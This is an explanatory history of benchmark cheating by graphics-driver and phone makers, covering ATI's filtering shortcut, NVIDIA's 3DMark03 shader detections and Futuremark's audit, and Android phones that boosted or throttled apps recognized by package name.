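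Reviewers normally checked filtering by giving each mipmap a different color, so that blended areas appeared as gradual changes of color. ATI's Radeon X800 passed because its driver did full trilinear filtering when it detected colored mipmaps. The German site Computerbase caught this when it found that *Call of Duty*, another game on id's engine, ran considerably slower on the X800 with colored mipmaps than with ordinary ones. Computerbase then compared screenshots taken with bilinear and trilinear filtering. They differed a lot on an older ATI card but very little on the X800, so the newer card wasn't doing the full blend in normal play.

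Computerbase's check resembled a renaming test, except that it changed the game's data instead of its name. It worked only if the change did not itself affect speed. Carmack said that coloring the mipmaps should have no effect on speed in id's engine, and it had none on NVIDIA's 6800. In *Unreal Tournament*, however, colored mipmaps slowed every card because of the way the game created them, so the same test would have given false positives there.

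ATI's behavior could be defended on technical grounds. The shortcut is safest when each mipmap is just a shrunken copy of the one before. Colored mipmaps are not, so it might be reasonable for a driver to do the full blend for them. AnandTech considered this a valid optimization. But it also meant that reviewers running the standard test saw better filtering than players were getting. Carmack called the shortcut a "cheat" but a "pretty sensible" one with minimal effect on the picture, and regretted that drivers analyzed mipmaps to hide it.

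ATI staff defended the method in a 2004 online chat, *Chat Transcript*. They saw no need for an off switch if the picture was as good or better, but said they would consider adding one if users showed it was worthwhile. They pointed out that the method didn't depend on recognizing a program, so it stayed on during Microsoft's certification tests. By contrast, Chen described vendors that submitted a driver with its risky optimizations turned off, then shipped the certified driver with an installer that turned them on.

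### Game profiles in the open

Later in 2004 ATI went back to recognizing games by name, but this time it announced it. A driver feature called Catalyst AI applied special settings to particular games. Users could turn it off, which also gave them full trilinear filtering whenever they asked for it. ATI promised not to detect any benchmarks.

In the game *Doom 3*, for example, the driver replaced part of a shader, a small program that works out how surfaces look. The original looked up the brightness of highlights in a table, but ATI's chips could calculate it faster. ATI's engineers chose the formula whose finished pictures best matched the original's, so the result differed slightly from id's. AnandTech approved, although it thought that asking id for the exact formula might have been safer. For *Counter-Strike: Source*, the driver changed how it cached data in a way that would have slowed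 other games. Some name-based tuning is therefore justified, because no single setting suits every program.

AnandTech could test this by turning Catalyst AI on and off, which served the same purpose as a renaming test but didn't require editing a program. *Doom 3* ran faster with Catalyst AI on, while the benchmark AquaMark 3 ran at the same speed either way, as ATI had promised.

Per-game profiles are now routine. NVIDIA and AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, list newly supported games when they release drivers, and their software lets users adjust many settings for each game. A profile is acceptable if the picture looks the same, the vendor discloses what it has done, and users can turn the profile off. The first condition matters most, but it can't require every pixel to match because different chips round their arithmetic differently, so AnandTech's standard was that a game should look the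 way its developers intended. Disclosure lets reviewers allow for the tuning, and an off switch lets them measure its effect. The switch also lets players disable the profile if a game update breaks it, as Carmack worried could happen.

Even a profile that meets all three conditions makes the game a less reliable guide to other games, so reviewers still need to test several. The case for profiles also depends on people playing the game. In *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations* (2009), The Tech Report found it hard to condemn tuning that made a game smoother without harming the picture, but noted that tuning for an artificial benchmark can improve only the score. 3DMark03, another artificial benchmark, was at the center of a 2003 dispute over NVIDIA's drivers.

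## NVIDIA's graphics drivers and 3DMark03, 2003

Futuremark released 3DMark03 in February 2003 to test graphics cards built for DirectX 9, then the newest version of Microsoft's interface. Beyond3D, a site about graphics hardware, explained that the overall score came from four scenes that imitated games. Separate "feature tests" measured particular abilities of the chip. The camera followed the same path through each scene every time, so all cards were supposed to draw the same pictures.

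The benchmark came at a bad time for NVIDIA. GameSpot's *Nvidia accused of cheating in 3DMark 03* says ATI had taken the speed lead in 2002 and NVIDIA hoped to regain it with the GeForce FX 5900. NVIDIA had also left Futuremark's beta program, in which hardware makers paid to help design the benchmark. A post in the forum thread *Nvidia Against 3D Mark 2003* lists NVIDIA's objections to the finished benchmark, including that the first scene was unrealistically simple and that many of the effects relied on features that ATI promoted but games at the time rarely used.

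NVIDIA tuned its drivers for 3DMark03. In a message posted on TechSpot, Futuremark said it was hiding all results from three NVIDIA driver versions "officially stated as optimized for 3DMark03" because it could not verify them.

### The camera leaves its path

In May 2003 the review site ExtremeTech noticed that 3DMark03 scores with NVIDIA's new driver, version 44.03, did not match the results from its own tests with eight real games. According to an excerpt on Neowin, ExtremeTech first attributed the mismatch to the choice of games, seven of which did not use the newer kinds of effects that 3DMark03 tested. It then concluded that the driver was probably taking shortcuts.

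Members of the beta program had a developer version of 3DMark03 with a "free camera", which let them steer away from the fixed path during a test. When they did this on NVIDIA cards, parts of the scenery were smeared or missing. Futuremark investigated, and its *Audit Report* (2003), published on May 23, lists eight places where the driver recognized some part of the benchmark and changed how it ran.

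Most of the eight involved shaders. A vertex shader runs on every corner of every triangle in a scene, mostly to calculate its position on the screen. A pixel shader calculates the color of each pixel. The driver sends both kinds to the chip, so it can first compare each shader with a stored list.

| What the driver did | What it recognized |
|---|---|
| Skipped clearing the image buffer | The loading screen; a vertex shader in game test 2; a vertex shader in game test 3 |
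| Cut away part of the sky | A vertex shader in game test 4 |
| Replaced a shader with a faster one | The water and sky pixel shaders in game test 4 |
| Unexplained speed-up | A vertex shader in game test 1; the shaders in the feature tests |

**Skipped clearing.** A card draws each new picture in a hidden area of memory, the back buffer, while the screen shows the previous one. Programs usually tell the card to clear this area first. Skipping the clear saves work, and it doesn't change the result if the new picture covers every pixel. But game test 2 takes place in and around a spaceship, and without clearing, the stars would smear whenever outer space was in view. NVIDIA's driver therefore cleared the buffer only when the benchmark's own cameras showed space. A tester who kept the free camera outside the ship for the whole test could see the smearing start and stop.

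A clip plane is an imaginary flat surface in a scene, and the graphics chip discards everything on one side of it. NVIDIA's driver added two clip planes to game test 4, just outside what the default camera angles showed. Nobody watching the normal test could see that anything was missing, but with the free camera, the sky ended abruptly.

Games also avoid drawing what the player can't see, but they have to work out what is hidden from the camera's current position. NVIDIA's clip planes were fixed, and they gave the right picture only because someone at NVIDIA had studied the camera's path in advance. In a game, where the player controls the camera, the same planes would soon have left part of the sky undrawn.

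The driver also replaced the benchmark's water and sky shaders with NVIDIA's own, a trick that didn't depend on the camera. On some systems, replacing the water shader alone more than doubled the frame rate in the early part of the test. The picture was slightly wrong even on the camera's fixed path, but viewers had nothing to compare it with. Futuremark found the difference by comparing the picture with the output of other cards and of Microsoft's reference rasterizer, a program that draws a scene as DirectX specifies.

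Calculating with less precise numbers can make a shader run faster. The Register's *FutureMark* noted that ATI's best chip used 24-bit fractions, while NVIDIA's could switch between 32-bit fractions, 16-bit fractions and 12-bit integers. Futuremark gave lower precision as an example of an illegitimate shortcut, but didn't establish exactly how NVIDIA's replacement shaders saved time.

Futuremark couldn't explain the speed-up in game test 1 either. In the feature tests, it found that blocking the detection cut performance on the most advanced pixel shaders by more than half.

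### Swapping two registers

Strange pictures could have come from an ordinary driver bug, so Futuremark also needed to show that the driver was recognizing the benchmark. Renaming the program, as HardOCP had done with Quake III, would have been no help against a driver that looked at the shaders themselves. Futuremark instead made trivial changes to the code. In most cases it was enough to swap two registers, the small storage slots in which a chip keeps intermediate results. This invented shader adds two amounts of light:

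```
Original                      Altered
r0 = sunlight * color         r1 = sunlight * color
r1 = lamplight * color        r0 = lamplight * color
output r0 + r1                output r1 + r0
```

The two versions do the same arithmetic, but a driver that looks for an exact copy of the original will miss the altered one. All eight detections stopped working after changes like this.

On Futuremark's test machine, a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 points on the old version of 3DMark03, build 320, and 4,679 on the altered version, build 330. The score fell by 1,127 points, or 19.4%. The audit mistakenly gives the drop as 24.1%, which is how much the detections had inflated the score relative to build 330. Tests by ZDNet, reported in Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims*, found that NVIDIA's latest cards lost between 14 and 22%.

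Cards from other makers served as a control, and their overall scores stayed within the 3% margin of error. ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro lost 1.9%, but almost all of that came from an 8.2% drop in game test 4, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver was also recognizing that test.

Within days, ATI admitted that it had optimised its driver for 3DMark03. Its spokesman Chris Evenden, quoted in The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*, said that the driver rearranged the instructions in the water and sky shaders to suit ATI's chips. He said the new shaders were mathematically identical to Futuremark's and did not affect the picture. ATI still promised to remove them in its next driver release, because they could cast doubt on benchmark results. It apparently did so, according to an article excerpted on TechSpot.

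ATI's driver rearranged only two shaders that it recognized, so buyers couldn't tell from the gain how it would handle the shaders in a game. This was still a much milder offense than NVIDIA's, since the ATI card drew the whole scene at full precision. The Register asked whether getting the same picture faster wasn't simply what drivers were supposed to do.

### Futuremark withdraws the word "cheat"

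NVIDIA first responded by questioning the test. A representative told GameSpot that the company had no chance to work with Futuremark on the shaders, as it would with a game developer, because it was outside the beta program. The representative added that Futuremark seemed to have deliberately created a scenario that made NVIDIA's products look bad.

Ten days after the audit, Futuremark and NVIDIA issued a joint statement, which TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003) reproduces in full. Futuremark had said in May that NVIDIA's methods were "totally different from optimization". It now said that, with a deeper understanding of the situation, it considered them "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". It said that graphics chips had become programmable and that each design had its own best way of running a shader. It added that PCMark2002, another of its benchmarks, already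 contained separate code for AMD and Intel processors, and that it would consider doing something similar for graphics.

This argument has some merit. Game developers did write separate shaders for NVIDIA cards, often with NVIDIA's help, so a benchmark with one generic set of shaders might underestimate how well those cards ran games. But The Register predicted that if the benchmark used vendor-specific shaders, Futuremark would have to update it whenever a vendor found a new optimization, and any vendor whose code missed the deadline would complain of bias.

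The argument also covers only some of what Futuremark had found. A game developer might agree to a faster water shader, but no developer would want a sky that vanished when the player looked up. In their joint statement, Futuremark and NVIDIA didn't dispute any of the eight findings or offer new evidence about them. They confirmed that 3DMark03 prohibited changes to the workload and that Futuremark had therefore been obliged to block them. Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" but kept the patched version in force.

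Commercial pressure is a more likely reason for the reversal than new technical insight. Futuremark depended on hardware makers for money and cooperation, and The Register thought the company had tacitly admitted that it couldn't risk antagonizing NVIDIA. In August, Futuremark announced that NVIDIA had rejoined its development program.

### The scores climb back

By then NVIDIA's scores had already recovered. Tom's Hardware compared the audited driver, 44.03, with a newer one, 45.23, on the patched benchmark.

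| Test on build 330 | Driver 44.03 | Driver 45.23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, overall score | 4,729 | 5,715 | +21% |
| Game test 4 (fps) | 19.1 | 33.9 | +77% |
| Pixel shader 2.0 test (fps) | 19.4 | 47.7 | +146% |
| Fill rate, single texture | 1,479.9 | 1,479.6 | 0% |
| GeForce4 Ti 4800, overall score | 1,751 | 1,793 | +2% |

The first four rows are for the FX 5900 Ultra. Its gains were largest in tests where Futuremark had found tampered shaders, while its basic speed at filling pixels didn't change. The older GeForce4, which couldn't run the DirectX 9 tests, barely improved.

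A new driver can make shaders faster by honest means, so these numbers alone don't prove that NVIDIA was detecting the benchmark again. The TechSpot article on closely related NVIDIA drivers provides better evidence. According to the article, those drivers detected the shaders Futuremark had altered, and a script designed to block detection still made the FX 5900 Ultra much slower. *Nvidia Releases New Futuremark-Recommended Driver* (Sheerin, 2003) reported on August 14 that NVIDIA was advertising version 45.23 as the driver Futuremark recommended for an accurate 3DMark03 score.

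In September Futuremark (2003) published formal rules, after several months of talks with the hardware makers. A driver must not:

- change the picture quality that 3DMark requests;
- detect 3DMark "directly or indirectly", unless Futuremark approves this to fix a specific hardware error;
- use optimizations based on empirical data from 3DMark.

General optimizations remained legal as long as they benefited applications in general and the picture was mathematically consistent with the reference rasterizer's.

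The rule on empirical data covers cases that the rule on detection misses. NVIDIA's clip planes, for instance, relied on knowledge of where 3DMark's camera went, so they would break the empirical data rule however the driver decided when to switch them on. The rules also banned all optimizations specific to 3DMark, so the June dispute over whether to call them cheats no longer mattered. Futuremark accepted that such optimizations might be fine for games.

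### The second patch

On November 11 Futuremark released another patch, build 340, that again changed the code so that drivers would not recognize it. From then on, its official statistics would include only scores from this build run with approved drivers. In the Beyond3D forum thread *Futuremark Announces Patch for 3DMark03*, DaveBaumann posted scores from a pre-release copy. NVIDIA's GeForce FX 5950 Ultra fell from 6,412 points to 5,538, while ATI's Radeon 9800 XT went from 6,435 to 6,436, which put ATI's card 16% ahead.

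NVIDIA said that the patch had handicapped its "unified compiler", a part of the driver that reorders a shader's instructions and chooses its registers to suit the GeForce FX. A company spokesman quoted in the same thread claimed that the computer's main processor now did this work. Futuremark replied, as DVHardware reported, that 3DMark03 communicates with DirectX and not with the driver, so it could not turn the compiler off. According to Futuremark, the patch had only changed the order of some instructions or the registers they used.

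Futuremark had the stronger argument. The compiler's job was to choose the instruction order and the registers, so a different starting order should have caused little loss of speed. *NVIDIA his comment to Futuremark his statements* (De Maesschalck, 2003) reproduces a statement in which NVIDIA's public relations director, Derek Perez, acknowledged that the technology used a "fingerprinting mechanism" to evaluate shaders and in some cases substituted "hand tuned shaders". DVHardware's *NVIDIA accuses Futuremark for disabling certain functions in their drivers* reports that Beyond3D found small differences between the images from the two builds on NVIDIA cards, which a compiler that only rearranged instructions should not have caused.

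Tridam, another forum poster, tried a more direct experiment by running the two shaders from 3DMark03's pixel shader test in a different program. NVIDIA's card used driver 52.16, the version DaveBaumann had tested. The 3DMark03 figures are in frames per second, and the other program's figures are in millions of pixels per second.

| | GeForce FX 5950 | Radeon 9800 XT | ATI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
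| Inside 3DMark03 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 3% |
| First shader elsewhere, 32-bit on NVIDIA | 71.6 | 112.1 | 57% |
| Second shader elsewhere, 32-bit on NVIDIA | 49.1 | 71.3 | 45% |
| First shader elsewhere, 16-bit on NVIDIA | 99.4 | 112.1 | 13% |
| Second shader elsewhere, 16-bit on NVIDIA | 61.7 | 71.3 | 16% |

In one person's test, NVIDIA's card kept up with ATI's only inside the benchmark. In another program it was slower, even with less precise 16-bit arithmetic. That program may have used the shaders somewhat differently, but the test rightly checked whether the speed carried over to other software.

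Some of the gain carried over to the other program. At 32-bit precision, the newer driver ran the second shader 41% faster there than driver 45.23 did, though it ran the first 3% slower. So the compiler was real and could produce a general optimization, but it couldn't account for the whole 87% gain in 3DMark03.

In December NVIDIA's scores rose again. NVIDIA's *ForceWare Graphics Drivers Release Notes* (2003) list "Re-enabled NVIDIA's compiler technology for 3DMark03 Patch 340 performance" among the resolved issues for driver 53.03. A general compiler would not need to be re-enabled for one build of one benchmark. Legit Reviews' *nVidia and FutureMark’s 3DMark03* found that the new driver changed the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra but not of the cheaper 5600 Ultra. Futuremark did not approve the driver and told a reviewer that it broke the rules on some cards.

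### Why patches couldn't end the contest

Each patch worked until NVIDIA released its next drivers. A driver maker could download the patched benchmark, see what had changed and add the new shaders to its list, which one poster in Tridam's thread estimated would take three minutes. Futuremark had to find which parts of the benchmark the driver recognized, change them without altering the workload, and persuade everyone to install the new version.

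Scrambling the shaders differently on every run would have made detection harder, but a driver could still have renumbered each shader's registers in order of first use before checking its list. The two versions of the invented shader above would then have looked identical. Changing the camera path on every run would have been a stronger defense against fixed clip planes, but it would not have stopped drivers from replacing shaders, and two cards would have drawn different scenes unless they were given the same path.

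The approved driver list was more promising because it could penalize cheating. Futuremark weakened it at the start by approving driver 52.16, whose optimizations the new patch had just blocked. According to DVHardware, Futuremark reasoned that the driver now gave a valid score on build 340 and that customers needed comparable scores above all. Posters in DaveBaumann's thread objected that this left vendors little incentive not to cheat. Their objection had merit, because a vendor that got caught lost only the points it shouldn't have had and kept the benefit of every review published before the patch. Futuremark was stricter when it refused to approve driver 53.03, which excluded scores from NVIDIA's newest driver from the official comparisons.

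Rules and approval didn't stop the practice entirely. In 2009 an Intel driver detected a later benchmark, 3DMark Vantage, by its file name, and TechPowerUp (2009) pointed out that this violated the benchmark's driver policy. A system with Intel's G41 chipset scored 2,931 points normally and 2,132 after the reviewer renamed the file, so detection had inflated the score by 37%. In the figures quoted on TechPowerUp, an AMD system scored 2,161, close to the Intel system's 2,132, but ran the game *Crysis Warhead* twice as fast.

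The current rules are stricter about shaders. Futuremark's driver policy prohibits drivers from replacing or altering any of them, and UL Solutions' *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* require a device to run a benchmark "as if it were any other application". In 2022 Intel told UL that drivers for its Arc graphics cards contained optimizations that so far helped only two 3DMark tests. UL marked results from those drivers "Graphics driver not approved". Intel then added a switch for the optimizations, and UL approved later drivers only with the optimizations turned off.

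## Phones that ran faster when they recognized a benchmark app, 2013 onward

Phone makers' software recognized a benchmark app by name and ran the phone's chips faster while the app was open. This raised the benchmark score without changing the benchmark's code or output. It was possible because phones constantly adjust their own speed.

### How a phone sets its clock speed

A chip's clock frequency is the number of cycles it runs each second, and more cycles mean more work. A desktop computer can stay near its top frequency for hours because it has fans and mains power. A phone has a small battery and usually no fan, so it runs slowly whenever it can. Part of its operating system, the governor, raises the frequency and switches on more cores when the processor's load rises, and does the opposite when the load falls. Many phones also have both "big" cores for speed and "little" cores that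 use less power.

Higher frequencies usually need a higher voltage, and Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, point out that power rises with the square of the voltage:

power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Suppose a chip needs 5% more voltage to run 11% faster. Its power use is multiplied by 1.05² × 1.11, an increase of about 22%, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. If the phone gets too hot, it lowers the frequency, which engineers call thermal throttling.

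The governor also takes a moment to react, because the processor has to detect heavy use before it speeds up or turns on more cores, as TechSpot's *Samsung caught optimizing the Galaxy S4 for benchmarks* explains. A phone maker can therefore raise a benchmark score by starting the benchmark at full speed, which other apps reach a little later. It can also give the benchmark a frequency or a power limit that other apps never get.

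Benchmark apps are easy to recognize because every Android app has a unique package name. Android Authority notes that a manufacturer only has to add code that looks for the names of popular benchmarks.

### The Galaxy S4's "BenchmarkBooster"

In 2013 Andrei Frumusanu, posting on Beyond3D's forum as AndreiF, alleged that the international version of Samsung's Galaxy S4, which used the Exynos 5 Octa chip, reserved its top graphics frequency for certain benchmarks. Klug and Shimpi (2013) checked the claim for AnandTech in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* by reading the graphics clock while different apps ran. The graphics processor ran at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games, but at 532 MHz in the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1.

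Kishonti had renamed GLBenchmark to GFXBench for version 2.7.0 and confirmed to the reviewers that the low-level tests were identical in the two versions, so they could run the same tests under two names. The phone raised its graphics clock by 10.8% only for GLBenchmark, where it drew 43.2 million triangles a second, 13.9% more than the 37.9 million it drew in GFXBench. The processor may explain the rest of the gain. The phone used its big cores at 1.2 GHz or higher whenever GLBenchmark was open, even at the menu, but switched to its little cores at 500 MHz for GFXBench.

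Klug and Shimpi traced this to a Samsung app that controlled frequencies. The app contained the word "BenchmarkBooster" and a list naming Quadrant, AnTuTu, Benchmark Pi and the free version of Linpack. GLBenchmark wasn't on the list, and it was unclear how the phone recognized it. The Qualcomm version of the S4 also held its processor at top speed in these benchmarks, but had no special graphics frequency.

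Samsung denied trying to improve benchmark results. It said that 533 MHz was available to apps that people usually run in full screen, such as its browser, gallery, camera and video player, and "certain benchmarking apps". It said that some games ran at 480 MHz because long sessions might overload the phone. Shimpi and Klug tested this explanation the same day.

| App | Highest graphics frequency seen |
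|---|---|
| Samsung's browser, gallery and video player | 266 MHz |
| *Modern Combat 4*, a game | 480 MHz |
| Samsung's camera | 532 MHz, for no more than a second at a time |
| AnTuTu, a benchmark | 532 MHz, sustained |

The phone also had a "boost mode" setting, which benchmarks turned on but Samsung's own apps didn't. Full-screen use can't have been the reason, because GLBenchmark and GFXBench both ran in full screen. Engadget's *Samsung caught boosting benchmark performance numbers on Exynos devices (updated)* (2013) also reported that Samsung had not explained the "BenchmarkBooster" code.

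Shimpi and Klug accepted that it made sense to keep games at a lower frequency to limit heat. But the lower frequency made the benchmark scores more misleading, because people use a graphics benchmark mainly to predict how games will run.

### AnandTech's survey of 13 devices

In October 2013, Shimpi and Klug published *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, a survey of phones, tablets and one handheld game console. They tried seven benchmarks on each device to see whether it recognized them and went straight to its top processor frequency.

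| Device | Benchmarks boosted, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | 6 |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 10.1 (2014 edition) | 6 |
| HTC One | 4 |
| HTC One mini | 4 |
| Samsung Galaxy S4 (Qualcomm version) | 3 |
| Samsung Galaxy Tab 3 10.1 | 2 |
| ASUS Padfone Infinity | 2 |
| LG G2 | 2 |
| Motorola RAZR i and Moto X | 0 |
| Google Nexus 4 and Nexus 7 | 0 |
| NVIDIA Shield | 0 |

All eight devices that boosted did so in AnTuTu, and seven did so in Vellamo. HTC's total includes GFXBench 2.7, which the survey's table marks as boosted even though the article's text says nobody targeted it. Shimpi and Klug accused every maker except Apple and Motorola of having shipped at least one boosting device, but they had not checked older Motorola phones.

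The HTC One and the Nexus 7 both used Qualcomm's Snapdragon 600 chip, but only the HTC One boosted its speed for benchmarks. This suggests that the company selling the device decided whether to boost, as Shimpi and Klug also believed. Google's Nexus devices didn't do it because the boost wasn't part of standard Android. Shimpi and Klug now thought this helped explain why, in their earlier review, the Nexus 4 had seemed so slow compared with phones that cheated.

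### Gains of 3%, 20% and 50%

Shimpi and Klug measured the benefit on the Galaxy Note 3 by running benchmarks under names that the phone didn't recognize.

| Test | Recognized | Not recognized | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndEBench | 16,802 | 16,093 | 4.4% |
| Basemark X, on screen | 16.0 fps | 15.5 fps | 3.3% |
| Basemark X, off screen | 13.5 fps | 12.3 fps | 10% |

The AndEBench comparison used two versions of the app, and some of the 4.4% came from differences in how the developers had compiled each version. The reviewers expected a gain of about 3% in Basemark X and could not explain the 10%.

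Ars Technica reported much larger gains on the same phone. In an article carried by MacSurfer, its reporter Ron Amadeo described "Stealthbench", a copy of Geekbench 3 with only the package name changed. The phone's multi-core score was 20% higher in Geekbench than in Stealthbench. Scores on other benchmarks also rose by about 20%, and the Linpack score rose by about 50%. The Note 3 normally turned off three of its four cores when idle and ran the fourth at 300 MHz, but with a benchmark open it kept all four at 2.3 GHz.

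The two sets of results are compatible, because the benefit of starting at full speed depends on the length of the test. Shimpi and Klug's graph of processor frequency showed that an unboosted test lost time only while the phone was speeding up, and they noted that these losses could add up in a benchmark that repeats many tiny loops. A hypothetical processor that takes 0.2 seconds to reach full speed, and averages half speed until then, would lose 0.1 seconds each time it speeds up.

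| Time at full speed | Time with a normal start | Gain from boosting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.1 s | 5% |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 20% |
| 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 50% |

A multi-core test may lose even more, since the phone also has to wake the sleeping cores. Amadeo thought 20% was too much to come from a change in idling alone, but did not establish what else the phone was doing.

Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) also reported that boosting inflated scores by up to 20%. Geekbench's developers had added a "boost detector" that sent them a report with every uploaded score. From thousands of these reports, they identified five Samsung and five Sony devices, all running Android 4.3, that ran faster for Geekbench 3. Samsung removed the boost in its Android 4.4 update.

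### Correct answers at a misleading speed

NVIDIA's drivers had left parts of 3DMark03's sky undrawn, and ATI's had degraded the textures in Quake III. A boosted phone leaves no such evidence, because it does all of the benchmark's work and gets the right answers. It would pass the checks that SPEC uses to catch a faulty compiler, and its measured time is accurate. But the score falsely implies that other demanding apps will run at that speed on the same phone.

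One reader who commented on Klug and Shimpi's article didn't consider this cheating, since the processor really was that fast. Another asked whether people would accept a PC advertised as having a fast Intel i7 chip if the seller had slowed it to the level of an i3. The second reader had the better argument about the Galaxy S4's graphics, because games never got the 532 MHz that the benchmarks did. The argument is weaker for the processor cores, which other apps could also run at top frequency once the governor had reacted.

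Testers therefore have to look at clock speeds, heat and battery use instead of answers. Longer tests also help, because a phone running at full speed may overheat and slow down before the end. *Benchmark Cheating Strikes Back* (Serrafero and Zimmerman, 2017) says many developers lengthened their benchmarks for this reason. Longer tests, bad publicity, removals from score lists and a class action against Samsung made boosting less attractive, and most large phone makers stopped for a few years.

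### Boosting returns

Serrafero and Zimmerman found in January 2017 that the OnePlus 3T checked for Geekbench and five other benchmarks by name. Primate Labs built them a disguised version of Geekbench 4 called "Bob's Mini Golf Putt". The phone's little cores spent 86.8% of their time at top frequency in the public version and 29.7% in the disguised one. The extra time at top frequency raised the multi-core score by only 4%, from 4,723 to 4,910, because the little cores did less of the work than the big ones.

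OnePlus promised to stop boosting benchmarks, but in June XDA Developers caught the OnePlus 5 doing it again. OnePlus had sent the phone to reviewers before launch, so their published scores were inflated too. In Geekbench, the little cores were at top frequency in 95% of readings, compared with 24.4% in a disguised version of the app. The multi-core score rose by about 5% on average, enough to put the phone ahead of others with the same chip, while the single-core score did not rise. The phone also recognized GFXBench, and its surface exceeded 50°C during a long test.

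Huawei went much further. Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) found in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour* that the company's newer phones, including Honor models, let recognized benchmarks use far more power. They tested the Honor Play with a version of GFXBench that the phone recognized and one that it didn't.

| GFXBench on the Honor Play | Speed | Power | Frames per joule of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
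| Not recognized | 66.5 fps | 4.39 W | 15.2 |
| Recognized | 127.4 fps | 8.57 W | 14.9 |

The phone ran 91% faster and used 95% more power. Each frame took about the same energy either way, so the main drawbacks were extra heat and a battery that would drain almost twice as fast. The gain was far larger than OnePlus's because the phone lifted a limit that slowed ordinary games the whole time they ran.

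In 2020 the chip maker MediaTek turned out to be supplying benchmark boosts to its customers. Frumusanu (2020), in *Mobile Benchmark Cheating*, became suspicious when an Oppo phone with a MediaTek chip beat another Oppo phone with a much better chip. UL gave him a disguised version of PCMark, a benchmark that imitates everyday tasks. The MediaTek phone's overall score was 30% higher in the public version, and its result for writing documents was up to 75% higher. A model of the same phone with a Qualcomm chip didn't cheat.

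Frumusanu found a list of benchmarks in the Oppo phone's software, many of them with a setting called "Sports Mode" that kept the memory at top speed and made the processor speed up more quickly. Phones from Vivo, Xiaomi, Realme, iVoomi and Sony contained nearly identical lists, and the oldest phone dated from 2016. Frumusanu had examined only the software files for some of these phones, so their scores may not all have risen as much as Oppo's. The Oppo list also included a private edition of GFXBench used by reviewers. AnandTech had responded to the 2013 cases by giving its benchmarks names that weren't public, but this works only until a company learns the names.

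### Slowing down everything else

A phone maker can create the same gap between benchmarks and other apps by slowing down the other apps. Serrafero and Zimmerman described an early case, the Meizu Pro 6, which turned off some of its processor cores outside benchmarks. In a disguised version of Geekbench, its multi-core score fell from 5,092 to 3,168 and its single-core score from 1,594 to 822.

The OnePlus 9 Pro did this more selectively. Its Snapdragon 888 chip had one very fast core, plus medium and small ones. Frumusanu (2021), in *Examining OnePlus' Performance Behaviour*, noticed that the phone scored 61.5 on a web-browsing benchmark in Chrome, and 16.8 when he immediately reran it. A fresh installation of Vivaldi, a less popular browser, scored 107, which was normal for the chip.

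Frumusanu had to give his tests the names of popular apps to detect this. An unfamiliar name such as Stealthbench would not have worked, because the phone ran unfamiliar apps at full speed and the renamed benchmark would have scored as well as the original.

| Test | Disguised as | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC programs | Chrome | 20% |
| SPEC programs | Twitter | 36% |
| Geekbench 5 | Chrome or Twitter | 20% |
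| PCMark, writing | LinkedIn | 34% |
| PCMark, data manipulation | LinkedIn | 36% |

The OnePlus phone slowed down almost every popular app tested, including those from Google and Microsoft. It slowed down Uber but not its smaller rival Lyft. It also slowed down OnePlus's own apps and the settings menu. The demanding game *Genshin Impact* and all the benchmarks ran at full speed.

Samsung's version, the Game Optimizing Service (GOS), came to wide attention in March 2022, when users posted a list of 10,000 apps that it supposedly slowed down. SamMobile's *Samsung is artificially slowing down your Galaxy smartphone* (2022) reported that a South Korean YouTuber, Square Dream, had renamed 3DMark as *Genshin Impact* and got a much lower score. HotHardware's *Is Your Galaxy Phone's Performance Being Intentionally Gimped?* cites a video of such a test on a Galaxy S22 Ultra, in which the score fell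 from 2,618 to 1,141. The phone ran the same test more than twice as fast under the benchmark's own name as under the game's.

GOS also slowed the processor. When John Poole of Primate Labs tested the S22 Ultra with GOS active, its Geekbench scores dropped to 53.9% of normal on one core and 64.2% on multiple cores, according to Asia Business Daily's *S22 Faces "Automatic Performance Degradation" GOS Challenge*. Primate Labs found GOS on four generations of Samsung's main phones, going back to the Galaxy S10.

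A maker that slows down apps is harder to catch by running benchmarks alone than one that boosts benchmarks. The benchmark runs under the chip's normal limits, so the phone doesn't reach unusual temperatures and its score matches those of other phones with the same chip.

### The makers' defenses

Several companies said their phones provided speed when an app needed it. Samsung said the Note 3 maximized clock frequencies for "features that demand substantial performance", as quoted in PhoneArena's *Samsung denies cheating on benchmark tests*. Huawei said its software "intelligently adapts" when it recognizes a benchmark, according to HotHardware's *Huawei Accused Of Brazen Benchmark Cheating, Claims Everyone Else Is Doing It*. Oppo told Android Authority in 2018 that its phones ran games and benchmarks such as 3DMark at full speed and saved power in unknown apps.

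Renaming tests contradict this defense. Stealthbench, a renamed copy of Geekbench, needed just as much performance, but the Note 3 ran it more slowly. The phone also kept all its cores at top speed while a benchmark sat idle and needed almost no processing power. Amadeo decoded the list of 26 package names that triggered the boost, and all of them were benchmarks, including eight entries for Samsung's own.

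A better defense, which OnePlus made for the OnePlus 5 and MediaTek for Sports Mode, is that benchmarks should show what the hardware can do. Frumusanu partly agreed with MediaTek, as long as a benchmark measures only the chip and other apps can reach the same speeds. Someone choosing a chip for a new phone might want that measurement. But PCMark is meant to measure how responsive the whole phone feels in daily use, and Sports Mode also sped up file storage, which is a poor measure of the chip. OnePlus called its benchmark setting "natural and sustainable", although the GFXBench test had made the phone uncomfortable to hold.

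Huawei's head of software, Wang Chenglu, also told Frumusanu and Cutress that competitors in China were publishing unrealistic scores and that Huawei couldn't "stay silent". The Nexus 4's poor showing in 2013 suggests that this pressure was real. The pressure explains why Huawei cheated but doesn't excuse it, because customers still got benchmark scores that their phones couldn't match in games, and competitors had one more reason to cheat.

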